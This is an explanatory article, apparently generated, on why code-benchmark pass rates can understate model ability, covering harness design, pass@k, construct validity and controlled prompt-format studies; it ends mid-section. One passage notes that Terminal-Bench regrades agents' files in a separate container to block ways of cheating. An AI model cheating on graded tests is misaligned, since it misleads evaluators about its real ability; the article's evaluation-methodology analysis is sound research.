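# Low pass rates on code benchmarks: limits of the model or effects of the evaluation setup

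## How a code benchmark turns a model's output into a score

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic check for each one. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model, a program that predicts and continues text, can write software. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks whose submitted code passes all the graded tests. AI companies quote pass rates when they release a model, and some also use them in safety decisions. OpenAI adopted a benchmark called SWE-bench to help track how far its models could act on their own. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that OpenAI then found the benchmark underestimated its models' abilities.

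Pass rates on code benchmarks can be very low. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) reported the first results on that benchmark, in which the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. On version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, which came out in 2026, the best models solved about 34%. These scores depend on both the model and the evaluation setup, which consists of the prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on length and time, the machine, the tasks and the tests. A pass rate therefore cannot be read as the share of programming work that a model can do. A failure or success caused by the setup rather than by the model's ability is an artefact.

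### The benchmarks

HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python functions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval. Its 164 tasks were written by hand because the paper's model had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to existing exercises are easy to find. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, or Mostly Basic Programming Problems, which contains 974 tasks that crowdworkers wrote with beginners in mind. APPS, introduced in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), is larger and mostly harder. Its 10,000 problems come from coding websites and range from counting the vowels in a word to questions from programming competitions.

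SWE-bench tests models on whole repositories, the folders of code that make up a software project, rather than single functions. Its 2,294 tasks are real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code to resolve each one. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released after professional developers had screened them for vague descriptions and unfair tests, though the research group Epoch AI now marks even this subset as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. Their known solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in one or two files for the original SWE-bench.

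Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line and a task to complete there, such as building the Linux kernel from source code. It launched with 80 tasks and has gone through several revisions since. Version 4.0, from 2026, allows eight hours per task.

### One function, from task text to verdict

In one simple HumanEval task, the model has to complete a Python function called `incr_list`, which takes a list of numbers and returns the list with 1 added to each.

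The task text consists of the function's opening line, a one-sentence description and two examples, one of which shows [1, 2, 3] becoming [2, 3, 4]. It comes with a set of tests and a reference solution, which is code known to be correct. This text is hard to misread, but other tasks are more ambiguous. One MBPP task asks for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle", and a programmer who interprets that sensibly may still get a different number from the one in the tests.

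Next the harness turns the task into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It also offers any tools, manages the conversation and determines when to stop. For HumanEval the prompt is little more than the task text itself. The MBPP prompt adds three tests that the code should pass, usually after a few solved problems in the same format. Hendrycks and colleagues put a label before each APPS problem and another where the answer should start. A line between the labels specifies whether the model should write a function that returns its result or a program that reads typed input and prints its output. Without that line, a model could print the right answer when the tests check only the returned value.

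The model then writes its response one token at a time, where tokens are fragments of words and symbols. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values allow less likely ones. The response ends when the model produces an end marker, reaches the output cap (the largest number of tokens it may write in one response), or produces a string that the evaluators chose as a stop signal. Chen and colleagues stopped their model whenever it began a new function, class, comment, `if` or `print` at the left margin, because otherwise it would keep writing more code. This doesn't harm `incr_list`, where the whole answer is the line `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, but a solution that relied on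 a helper function defined further down would lose the helper and crash.

The harness then has to find the code in the response. Chen's model continued the prompt, so the prompt and output together made a complete program. A chat model tends to reply with an explanation, then the function, then perhaps a short example of how to call it. A harness that takes the last block of code may therefore grade the example instead of the function.

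The grader runs the tests on the model's code and records pass or fail. Chen and colleagues ran generated programs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine and from the network, because nobody knows in advance what such a program will do. Each test calls the function with some input and compares the result with the expected one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 hidden tests per task, which are used only for grading and do not appear in the prompt. Each MBPP task has three visible tests, which the model can read while it works.

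Code benchmarks run tests instead of comparing the output with a reference solution because a correct program can be written in many ways. `incr_list` works just as well as a four-line loop, but the text of the two would have little in common. Running the code avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the machine. According to the HumanEval instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, some correct programs may fail when the computer runs short of memory.

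A program must pass every test to solve a task, so one that uses the right method but fails a test on empty lists gets the same score as an empty submission. Counting solved tasks can therefore give a much lower score than counting passed tests. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the model GPT-Neo passed about 15% of the tests on introductory problems but fully solved only about 4% of those problems.

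### An agent repairing a repository

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are now mostly used to test agents. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command. The harness does far more here than in the `incr_list` task, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. To keep the harness constant, the default view of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lists results from models that were all run in mini-SWE-agent.

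A small SWE-bench Verified task involving SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows the sequence. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The model gets this report and a copy of SymPy from just before the official fix, but not the tests. This report contains everything a solver needs, but some reports don't. OpenAI describes another SWE-bench task in which a hidden test accepts only a warning with one exact wording, which the report never mentions.

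The copy of SymPy is in a container, an isolated software environment with its own versions of everything the project depends on. If whoever builds the container installs a single wrong version, the tests can fail regardless of what the model does.

Then the loop starts. The model might first issue a command to search the project for `kernS`. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The model then opens the file, runs the faulty expression to reproduce the crash, edits a few lines and runs the expression again. All this text has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The repositories in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, too many to fit, so only some of the code can be included. Choosing, ordering and shortening the text to include is called context packing. If the harness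 cuts a long file off just above the faulty lines, the model never receives them, even if it would have recognised the mistake.

An agent can at least search for files itself. In the original experiments, Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick the files, put them into a single prompt and asked the model for the finished change in one response.

The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on turns, time or money. Deng and colleagues allowed 50 turns on SWE-bench Pro. A model that has found the fault but is still checking its repair when the turns run out may never submit anything.

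In SWE-bench the submission is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The grading procedure of Jimenez and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The grader restores the repository to its original state and installs it.
2. It adds the hidden tests, then applies the model's patch.
3. If the patch does not apply, the grader trims unnecessary lines from it, recalculates the line numbers in its headers and tries once more. After a second failure the score is 0, however sound the repair that the patch describes.
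4. The grader runs the tests and reads the results from the log.

Two groups of tests determine the score. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the official fix and passed after it. For the SymPy task, such a test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for (2*x)/(x-1). Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and they catch repairs that break something else. Every test in both groups must pass, and the grader treats a test missing from the log as failed. When a task asks for a new feature, a model can write a correct function and still fail because the tests call it by a different name. Deng and colleagues therefore state the expected names in the task description wherever this could happen.

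Terminal-Bench grades the state in which the agent leaves the container, rather than a patch. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components of each task: an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests check whether the program compiled or the server started, and the agent's own account of its work does not affect the score, as Scale Labs explains. Since version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, the harness copies the agent's files into a second container and grades them there, which prevents many ways of cheating. An agent can still fail by saving a file in the wrong place. Anthropic mentions tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at a particular path.

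### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the total number of tasks, so 82 passes on HumanEval's 164 tasks give 50%. Differences between pass rates are in percentage points, so going from 50% to 56% is a gain of 6 points.

Sampling is random, so the same model may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed. It makes more sense to think of each task as having its own probability of success, which can vary widely between tasks. For the largest version of Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, the probability was 0.9 on `incr_list`, 0.17 on a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.005 on one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

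Many papers therefore report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task passes. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and see whether any of them works, but the result then swings a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues make a larger number of attempts, n, count how many of them pass, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

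for each task, and then average over the tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all the groups of k attempts that one could draw from the n, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. The fraction is thus the chance of drawing nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success. If fewer than k attempts failed, no all-failure group exists and pass@k is 1.

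Suppose a model makes n = 10 attempts at a task and c = 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of attempts that passed. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. Computing pass@5 from pass@1 as 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 gives only 0.83. That estimate is too low on average because it amounts to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can appear several times in one group.

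With a pass@5 of 0.92, a user would get working code 92% of the time only if somebody could pick out a working program from the five. Chen and colleagues compare the figure to a choice by an oracle that has already seen the tests. For a user who takes the first answer, pass@1 is the relevant number. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

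How much pass@k rises with k depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. If the three tasks with the Codex probabilities above formed a benchmark, its pass@1 would be 0.36. With ten independent attempts per task, the score would rise to about 0.63. Most of the gain would come from the task with the odd numbers, whose chance of being solved rises from 0.17 to about 0.84. The easy task has little room to improve, and the hard one reaches only about 0.05.

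Attempts are not always independent, though. Anthropic points out that when several attempts run into the same limitation of the environment, such as too little memory, they fail together. More attempts do not help then. If c = 0, the formula gives 0 for every k, both when the model never found a method and when it wrote a correct function every time but the harness failed to pass it to the grader.

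## What a low score can and cannot prove

A model that repairs `kernS` without having seen the official fix has shown that it has the ability to do so. A model that fails may lack that ability, but it may also have run out of turns, received only half of the file, or written a sound repair that the grader could not apply. Gwern Branwen (2020) wrote in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it.

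Branwen was answering people who had tried one prompt on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and taken a bad answer as proof that the model couldn't do the task. Two critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had collected failures through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified GPT-3. When Douglas Summers-Stay tried the failed questions on GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. Branwen usually traced errors to a short context window, a poor prompt, random sampling, or the way the software splits text into tokens, which can hide individual letters and digits from the model. Branwen would consider a real limit of the model only after ruling these out.

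Some failures still look like real limits after such checks. Branwen gave GPT-3 more and more solved examples of a parity task, where the answer is 0 or 1, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to each answer. The probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. This doesn't prove that no prompt would work, but it is much better evidence of a limit than a wrong answer, because even a partly learned method should have moved the probabilities a little.

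Both passes and failures can mislead. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a student who cheats on a test with one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. They argue that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom its failures, and that both are open to doubt. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model that picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would write a correct `incr_list` function, but nobody would credit it with the ability to program.

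So the asymmetry holds only for genuine passes, not those due to luck, copied solutions or faulty tests. "Can solve" also needs a minimum success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's feasible tasks as those where its chance of success, within a fixed computing budget, exceeds a stated threshold. Of the three Codex tasks with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, the model can solve one at a threshold of 0.5, two at 0.1, and all three at 0.001.

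### Different abilities, same score

The argument is easier to examine as a formula. Let p be the pass rate and a the share of tasks that the model can solve. The setup loses a share e of those, for instance by cutting answers short. Of the tasks that the model cannot solve, a share f pass wrongly, for instance because the tests are weak. Then

p = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model can solve 80 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, but errors in the evaluation setup make it fail 30% of those tasks and pass 5% of the rest. It loses 24 of the 80 tasks and gains 1 of the other 20, so it scores 57. A weaker model that can solve only 57 tasks would also score 57 in a setup without these errors, so a reader cannot tell the two models apart from the score alone.

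In the formula, a score sets a lower limit on a when f is known, but it sets no useful upper limit unless e can be limited too. If f is 0, a must be at least as large as p. Even if f is 0.05, a score of 0.57 still requires a to be at least 0.52/0.95, or about 0.55. Claude 2's early score of 1.96% on SWE-bench would fit a model that could solve about 2% of the tasks in a setup that failed none of its correct solutions. It would fit equally well a model that could solve 10% in a setup that failed four out of five of them.

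If e and f are known, the formula gives

a = (p − f) / (1 − e − f)

which for the first model is 0.52/0.65 = 0.8. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. People label a sample of the answers, and the judge's mistakes on that sample provide the two error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With e = 0.6 and f = 0.3, for example, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of one point in p shifts the estimate of a by ten points.

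Code benchmarks have a harder version of this problem. A programmer can tell whether the grader wrongly rejected a submission by reading it, but nobody can tell from an empty submission whether the model could have solved the task. Estimating e therefore requires experiments that change the setup.

Rankings are safer than absolute scores only when the models have the same e and f, and these add up to less than 1. The model that can solve more tasks then also scores higher, though the gap shrinks. If e differs between the models, the order can flip. A second model with a = 0.7, e = 0.1 and f = 0.05 would score 64.5%, above the first model's 57%, although it can solve ten fewer tasks out of 100.

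The formula simplifies by treating e and f as single numbers. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model from educational testing that has two similar errors, "slipping" and "guessing", and gives each task its own values for them. A slip can be the test-taker's own carelessness, whereas e covers only losses that the setup causes. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to decide how to classify a model's occasional random mistakes, which depends partly on the threshold in the definition of a.

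### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is something that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can measure directly, such as personality or, here, programming ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it targets. Score differences that come from anything other than the construct are called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, if one model loses points for putting its code under the wrong heading and another doesn't, part of the gap between their scores has nothing to do with programming.

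Rerunning a benchmark does not correct a flaw in its setup. A harness that cuts off long programs will do so in every run, so the pass rate can be very stable and still far too low. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows a similar problem with simulated data, in which language models rate how appropriate learners' requests are in a second language. The simulation included a preference for longer answers. The models' ratings agreed well with one another, and the first five steps of the analysis missed the preference. Length correlated at 0.56 with the models' ratings but only 0.38 with human ones.

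*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a more demanding check. Scores on several benchmarks for the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). This check helps, but faults in a shared harness can also make scores rise and fall together.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, of which 5.7% concerned code generation. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured output format, which can itself be difficult to produce. They recommend testing that formatting skill separately, allowing retries, and checking whether failures correlate with something other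 than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. Spelling is fair to grade in a writing test, but *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) treats it as irrelevant in an automated scoring system with a different purpose. Similarly, saving a script in the right folder is irrelevant to a test of algorithms, but arguably part of the job in a test of agents that work at a command line.

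Millière and Rathkopf call a demand "auxiliary" if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Their clearest example is a grammar test by Hu and Frank. Asking a model which of two sentences is better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them. Explaining a judgement about grammar is a separate skill from tracking grammar, so the question format was an auxiliary demand.

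The second condition can be hard to apply. Lewis and Mitchell gave models puzzles of the form "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but with the alphabet scrambled. Performance fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a tool for running code. Both sides accept that performance fell but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability to reason by analogy. More runs of the same test would not resolve that disagreement.

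A score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) takes this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test. A pass rate of 57% may be a good estimate of how often a coding product works on such tasks but a poor estimate of what the model inside it can do. Evaluators also should not assume that an unchecked score is badly wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% does not mean 82% of the intended capability, but also that evaluators should not invent a correction when nobody has measured the error.

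### The case for disclosing the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that agents' scores on long tasks, which take many steps of tool use and error recovery, are not valid for comparing models unless the evaluators disclose the harness.

Zhang and colleagues start from the agent's loop, where the model has no memory between steps except what the harness passes on, and gets feedback on a mistake only if the harness returns the error. They therefore treat the harness as the controller of a feedback system and the model as one component. In their account, the harness determines whether the run keeps moving toward its goal, how quickly relevant information drops out of the context, and how long a correction takes to arrive.

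The harness makes self-correction possible, but whether it happens also depends on the model. In a bare harness with only a command line, a good model can still reread a file or run the tests, while a weaker one may do neither.

The paper also compares harness variance, which is how much a score changes across harnesses when the model stays the same, with model variance, which is how much it changes across models when the harness stays the same. Its "Binding Constraint Thesis" holds that harness variance is often as large as model variance or larger, provided that the tasks are long and the models are of similar ability. An experiment that varied both harness and model under these conditions and found more variance between models would count against the thesis.

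In the paper's experiment, with three models and three harnesses, average harness variance was 7.8 times average model variance. But Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and deliberately different harnesses, and both choices push the ratio up. They do not present 7.8 as a universal figure, and they acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of how different two harnesses are or of when two models are comparable. Without such measures, a defender of the thesis could dismiss an unfavourable result by saying that the models were too different to compare.

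The case for disclosure holds whatever that ratio is, because some harnesses help one model more than another, so the order of the models can change with the harness. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can run every model in one specified harness, which gives a ranking for that harness only, or they can run at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how the results vary. Epoch AI likewise recommends a standard harness for comparing models, but it recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much the best systems can do. It warns that tailoring the harness to each model risks optimising for the benchmark.

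### Ability under which conditions?

One objection is that a model has no ability apart from some set of conditions. Without a prompt, a way of choosing tokens and a limit on computation, it produces no program. Harding and Sharadin accept this and treat these as background conditions, while identifying the model with the mathematical function its parameters define. They also allow that a very complex harness may amount to a new model. The value of a in the formula therefore means little without stated conditions. For example, a larger output cap may remove an obstacle, or it may give the model more room to reason and so raise its ability under the new limits.

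There is also a practical objection that users always work with a model through some harness, so if a company's coding tool loses 24 good repairs, the company goes without them whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is the right way to judge a product, but reply that a comparison between models has to isolate the model's contribution. A failure caused by the harness can therefore count against the product without counting against the model.

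The more serious worry is that people can always blame the setup and never accept that a model lacks an ability. Branwen wrote that the question is whether any prompt works. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners hold a similar view, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. No number of failures can refute a claim of ability in this sense, because the next prompt or harness might work.

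The definition is also too generous. A harness that put the reference solution in the prompt would make almost any model "able" to solve the task. Harding and Sharadin therefore count only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task. They propose testing this by changing the input and checking how the answer responds. If the description of `incr_list` asks for 2 to be added instead of 1, the code should change, but rewording the same request should not change what the code does. This test excludes recited and copied answers, but the definition still requires only that some suitable conditions exist, so the worry about failures remains.

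*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires average performance over a range of tasks and prompts to stay above a baseline despite small changes in wording. Evaluators can test this by sampling prompts from the range. A model that succeeds with only one peculiar prompt has the ability by Branwen's standard but not by this one. Branwen's standard seems safer for judging whether a dangerous ability exists anywhere in a model, but the average is more informative for predicting ordinary use.

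Even under the generous definition, failed attempts to raise a score are some evidence of a real limit. Suppose an evaluator thinks a failure is equally likely to be an artefact or a real limit, and that the planned changes to the setup would turn 80% of artefacts, but no real limits, into passes. If the changes don't help, the probability of an artefact drops from 50% to about 17%. This does not prove that the model lacks the ability, but it makes that the more likely explanation.

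### What a claim of artefact must predict

A claim that the evaluation setup caused a low score is testable only if it names the cause and the failures it explains before anyone changes the setup. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) asks evaluators to locate each failure in the task or its environment, the record of the run, the evaluator, or the agent. "The output cap cut off these 24 programs" is specific enough to test, while "The harness was bad" is too vague.

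An explanation that blames the evaluation setup for particular failures also has to predict what happens when evaluators remove the supposed cause and change nothing else. Those failures should turn into passes more often than in a plain rerun, while failures with other causes should mostly remain. The change must not supply any part of the solution, and the new passes should hold up under additional tests. Otherwise, the score may have risen because of more undeserved passes rather than fewer failures caused by the setup. If the named failures remain, the explanation was wrong, and its defenders need a new one with its own prediction.

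Raising the output cap should produce different scores for the two models that both scored 57%. If the cap caused all of the first model's losses, that model should rise to about 81%, which counts the 80 tasks it can solve and the one that passes wrongly. The second model lost nothing to the cap, so it should stay at 57%.

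## Controlled experiments on prompt wording and answer format

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 257 MBPP tasks with two versions of the prompt. The model made 128 attempts at each task. The original prompts left out the name of the function that the tests call, and the model's pass@128 was 12.45%. When Fetanat added the names and generated new answers, pass@128 rose to 79.38%.

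That is a rise from 32 to 204 tasks. If those 204 are the tasks the model can solve within 128 attempts, the original prompts made it fail about 84% of them, which is the value of e in the earlier formula. A program named `count_squares` fails every test that calls `squares_in_rectangle`, even if it counts correctly, and further attempts help only if the model guesses the name. MBPP prompts usually reveal the name through their visible tests, so other MBPP scores may not be affected.

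Fetanat had also run the reference solutions through the grader, and all of them passed, but this check could not reveal the fault because those solutions already use the right names. The experiment covers only one model, but sampling new answers would be unlikely to change its pass@128 by 67 points on its own.

A good programmer would have failed with the original prompts too, because they lacked necessary information. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), Akli, Cordy and colleagues deliberately made three altered versions of each task description: one with a requirement removed, one with vaguer words and names, and one with typing and formatting errors. Ten models answered the unaltered and altered prompts at temperature 0. On HumanEval, removing a requirement lowered scores by an average of 11.8 points, vaguer wording by 7.1, and typing and formatting errors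 by 1.5.

One of these tasks asks for a function that inserts a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list. The altered description only says to insert the number into the list, although an example still shows the intended result. Stronger models did not reliably make up for such missing details. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points, slightly more than CodeLlama-34B, which had solved barely half of the original tasks.

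The same change lowered scores by an average of only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems. These problems often repeat a requirement in the description, the input limits and the worked examples, so a model can recover information missing from one sentence. HumanEval's short descriptions contain less repetition.

### Finding the code in the response

A prompt can contain everything the model needs and still lead to a failure if the harness cannot read the answer. Suppose the harness requires the solution to `incr_list` as JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. The model then has to put its program inside quotation marks, where JSON does not allow line breaks. It must write each line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, which the harness's parser turns back into a line break. If the model writes two backslashes, the parser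 produces a literal backslash and an n instead. The two-line function becomes a single line that Python cannot parse, and the grader records a failure even though the method was right.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, report that this mistake, if uncorrected, leads to pass rates near zero. Their harness first tries to parse the JSON, then searches for the field that should contain the code, then repairs common errors, and finally treats the response as plain text. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, had a simpler problem. Some responses had a stray `java` or `python` in front of the code, which often stopped it from compiling or running and could have reduced pass@1 to zero. They removed these labels before grading.

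Deleting a stray label does not change the program, but other repairs would correct the model's own errors. Fetanat also tested two further-trained versions of Qwen, which wrote invalid Python in 63% and 67% of their answers, mostly because of surplus or mismatched closing brackets. To check whether extraction caused the errors, Fetanat accepted any code block that parsed instead of only the last one. For the worse of the two versions, the share of valid answers stayed at 33.1%. The bracket errors were in the output itself, although damaged model files or faulty loading software may have caused them. A harness that deleted the surplus brackets would have raised the score and hidden the defect.

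In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) excluded 23 entire tasks because at least one attempt at each had gone wrong. Most of the faulty responses contained no code, while others hit the output cap or repeated themselves endlessly. Excluding these tasks keeps extraction problems out of the pass rates, but endless repetition is arguably a failure of the model, and leaving it out makes a model that does it often look better than it should.

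### How an edit tool can lose a correct repair

When a model changes an existing file, it usually writes only the change, and a tool puts this into the file. In the common search-and-replace format, an edit goes like this:

1. The model reads the file.
2. It sends the tool the lines to replace, copied from the file, and the lines that should take their place.
3. The tool searches the file for an exact copy of the old lines.
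4. If it finds exactly one, it makes the replacement. Otherwise it leaves the file alone and returns an error.
5. If the harness passes on the error and there are turns left, the model can try again.

In the SymPy task, a model could write a correct fix for `kernS` but copy one of the old lines with the wrong indentation. The tool would reject the edit, and the hidden tests would fail because the faulty code was still in place. Patches can fail in a similar way, because the unchanged lines they include around an edit have to match the file. Some newer tools give every line a short tag, so the model can show where its edit belongs without copying the old lines.

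*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy*, a report from the makers of the open-source coding tool Aider, is an early comparison of answer formats. On a benchmark for "laziness", where a model leaves comments in place of code it should have written, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 26% with search-and-replace and 59% with unified diffs, a patch format. This gain may not be due to fewer rejected edits. The report suggests that a format meant to be read by a program encourages the model to write out all the code, so the format may also have changed what the model wrote.

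Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI, made a far larger jump, from 6.7% to 68.3%, after a change of edit format. The figures come from a programmer's test of sixteen models and three edit tools on 180 small JavaScript repairs, with three runs per task. The programmer introduced the faults deliberately, and the instructions could name the faulty function and describe the repair, such as restoring a missing `if` statement. The test therefore mainly measured whether a model could make a known edit. The 6.7% came from the patch format, which was the worst of the three for nearly every model.

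Neither figure measures how much programming Grok can do, and the lower one clearly understates its ability to repair code. xAI reports that the same model scores 70.8% on SWE-bench Verified in xAI's own harness, on tasks that require it to find the fault as well as fix it. The tasks and harnesses differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model that completes most of those tasks should be able to restore a missing `if` more than one time in fifteen.

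Some rejected edits do not contain a good repair. In a follow-up test with Python, TypeScript and Rust, the models either copied the old lines exactly or sent something completely different from what the file contained. A more forgiving search would not have helped in the second case, because the model had made up the text it was supposed to copy. Neither line tags nor search-and-replace was clearly better in that test.

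### Twenty-seven prompts for the same tasks

Jadhav and colleagues varied three parts of the prompt together. The required answer format was free-form, JSON or XML, which puts content between labelled tags. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the task, was either absent or assigned the model a role, as a generic developer or as a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. The task was given alone, with a request to be thorough and accurate, or with a story about a production outage and the threat of losing a job.

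Testing the 27 combinations on 164 tasks with five OpenAI models took 22,140 evaluations. The tasks came from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 764 tests per task. The term "bare prompt" below refers to the combination with a free-form answer, no system prompt and no appeal.

| Model | Bare prompt | Best prompt | Worst prompt | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 84.8% | 70.1% | 14.6 |
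| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 87.8% | 75.0% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 90.9% | 84.8% | 6.1 |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 91.5% | 59.8% | 31.7 |

GPT-4.1's best and worst prompts differ by 10 of the 164 tasks. Jadhav and colleagues collected only one response per task and prompt, so chance may account for part of this difference. Comparing the highest and lowest of 27 scores also exaggerates random variation. The larger ranges are harder to attribute to chance, and they are big enough to change a ranking. On the bare prompt, GPT-4.1 leads GPT-4o by about ten points, but GPT-4o with its best prompt beats GPT-4.1 with its worst. o3-mini scores lowest on the bare prompt, but with its best prompt it has the highest score of any model.

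The bare prompt alone accounts for more than half of o3-mini's range, since the other 26 prompts all gave scores between 77% and 92%. The model scored 88.6% with JSON answers and 88.1% with XML, about 28 points above the bare prompt, although the paper's text gives the improvement as roughly 11. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that o3-mini, which reasons in hidden text before it answers, benefits from a template for the final answer, but they did not test this. Their explanation also doesn't account for why a system prompt or an urgent appeal, without any required format, raised the score to at least 77%.

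An extraction problem would fit the pattern better. The bare prompt was just the unfinished function, with no instruction on how to answer, so o3-mini may sometimes have returned only the missing lines, or code in a layout that the harness did not recognise. For free-form answers, the harness looked for a marked code block and otherwise tried to identify the function from its indentation. o3-mini also ran at temperature 1 instead of 0, and its hidden reasoning counted towards an output cap of 4,096 tokens, but both settings applied to all 27 prompts. The paper does not break down the failures on the bare prompt, and their cause remains unknown. The harness recorded how it extracted each answer, which could help identify the cause.

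The study's main claim is that instructions that are harmless alone can lower scores when combined. For GPT-4o-mini, adding up the separate effects of JSON, the senior developer role and the moderate appeal predicts a score of 85.4%. The actual score was 73.2%, 12.2 points lower. Over all eight combinations of three instructions, the shortfall averaged 7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.2 for GPT-4o, while both GPT-4.1 models scored slightly higher than predicted.

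These shortfalls are relative to the predicted scores, not to the bare prompt. GPT-4o-mini's 73.2% is one task below its score with the bare prompt. The model beat that score in six of the eight combinations, and GPT-4o never fell below its own. The instructions usually helped, but their benefits were not additive, so an evaluator who tests one change at a time could badly misjudge a prompt that combines several.

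### System prompts, examples and layout

The role in the system prompt made little difference in that study, less than 1.7 points on average for each of the four models other than o3-mini. Cheng and Mastropaolo tested five system prompts with increasingly specific instructions, ranging from 21 to 117 tokens. The longer prompts added rules, first to keep to the function's stated inputs and outputs, then to handle invalid inputs, to reason privately and to cover edge cases. They ran four models on CoderEval's 230 Python and 230 Java tasks, giving them no solved examples, three fixed ones, or three chosen for their similarity to the task. With two temperatures and both pass@1 and pass@5, this made 360 configurations.

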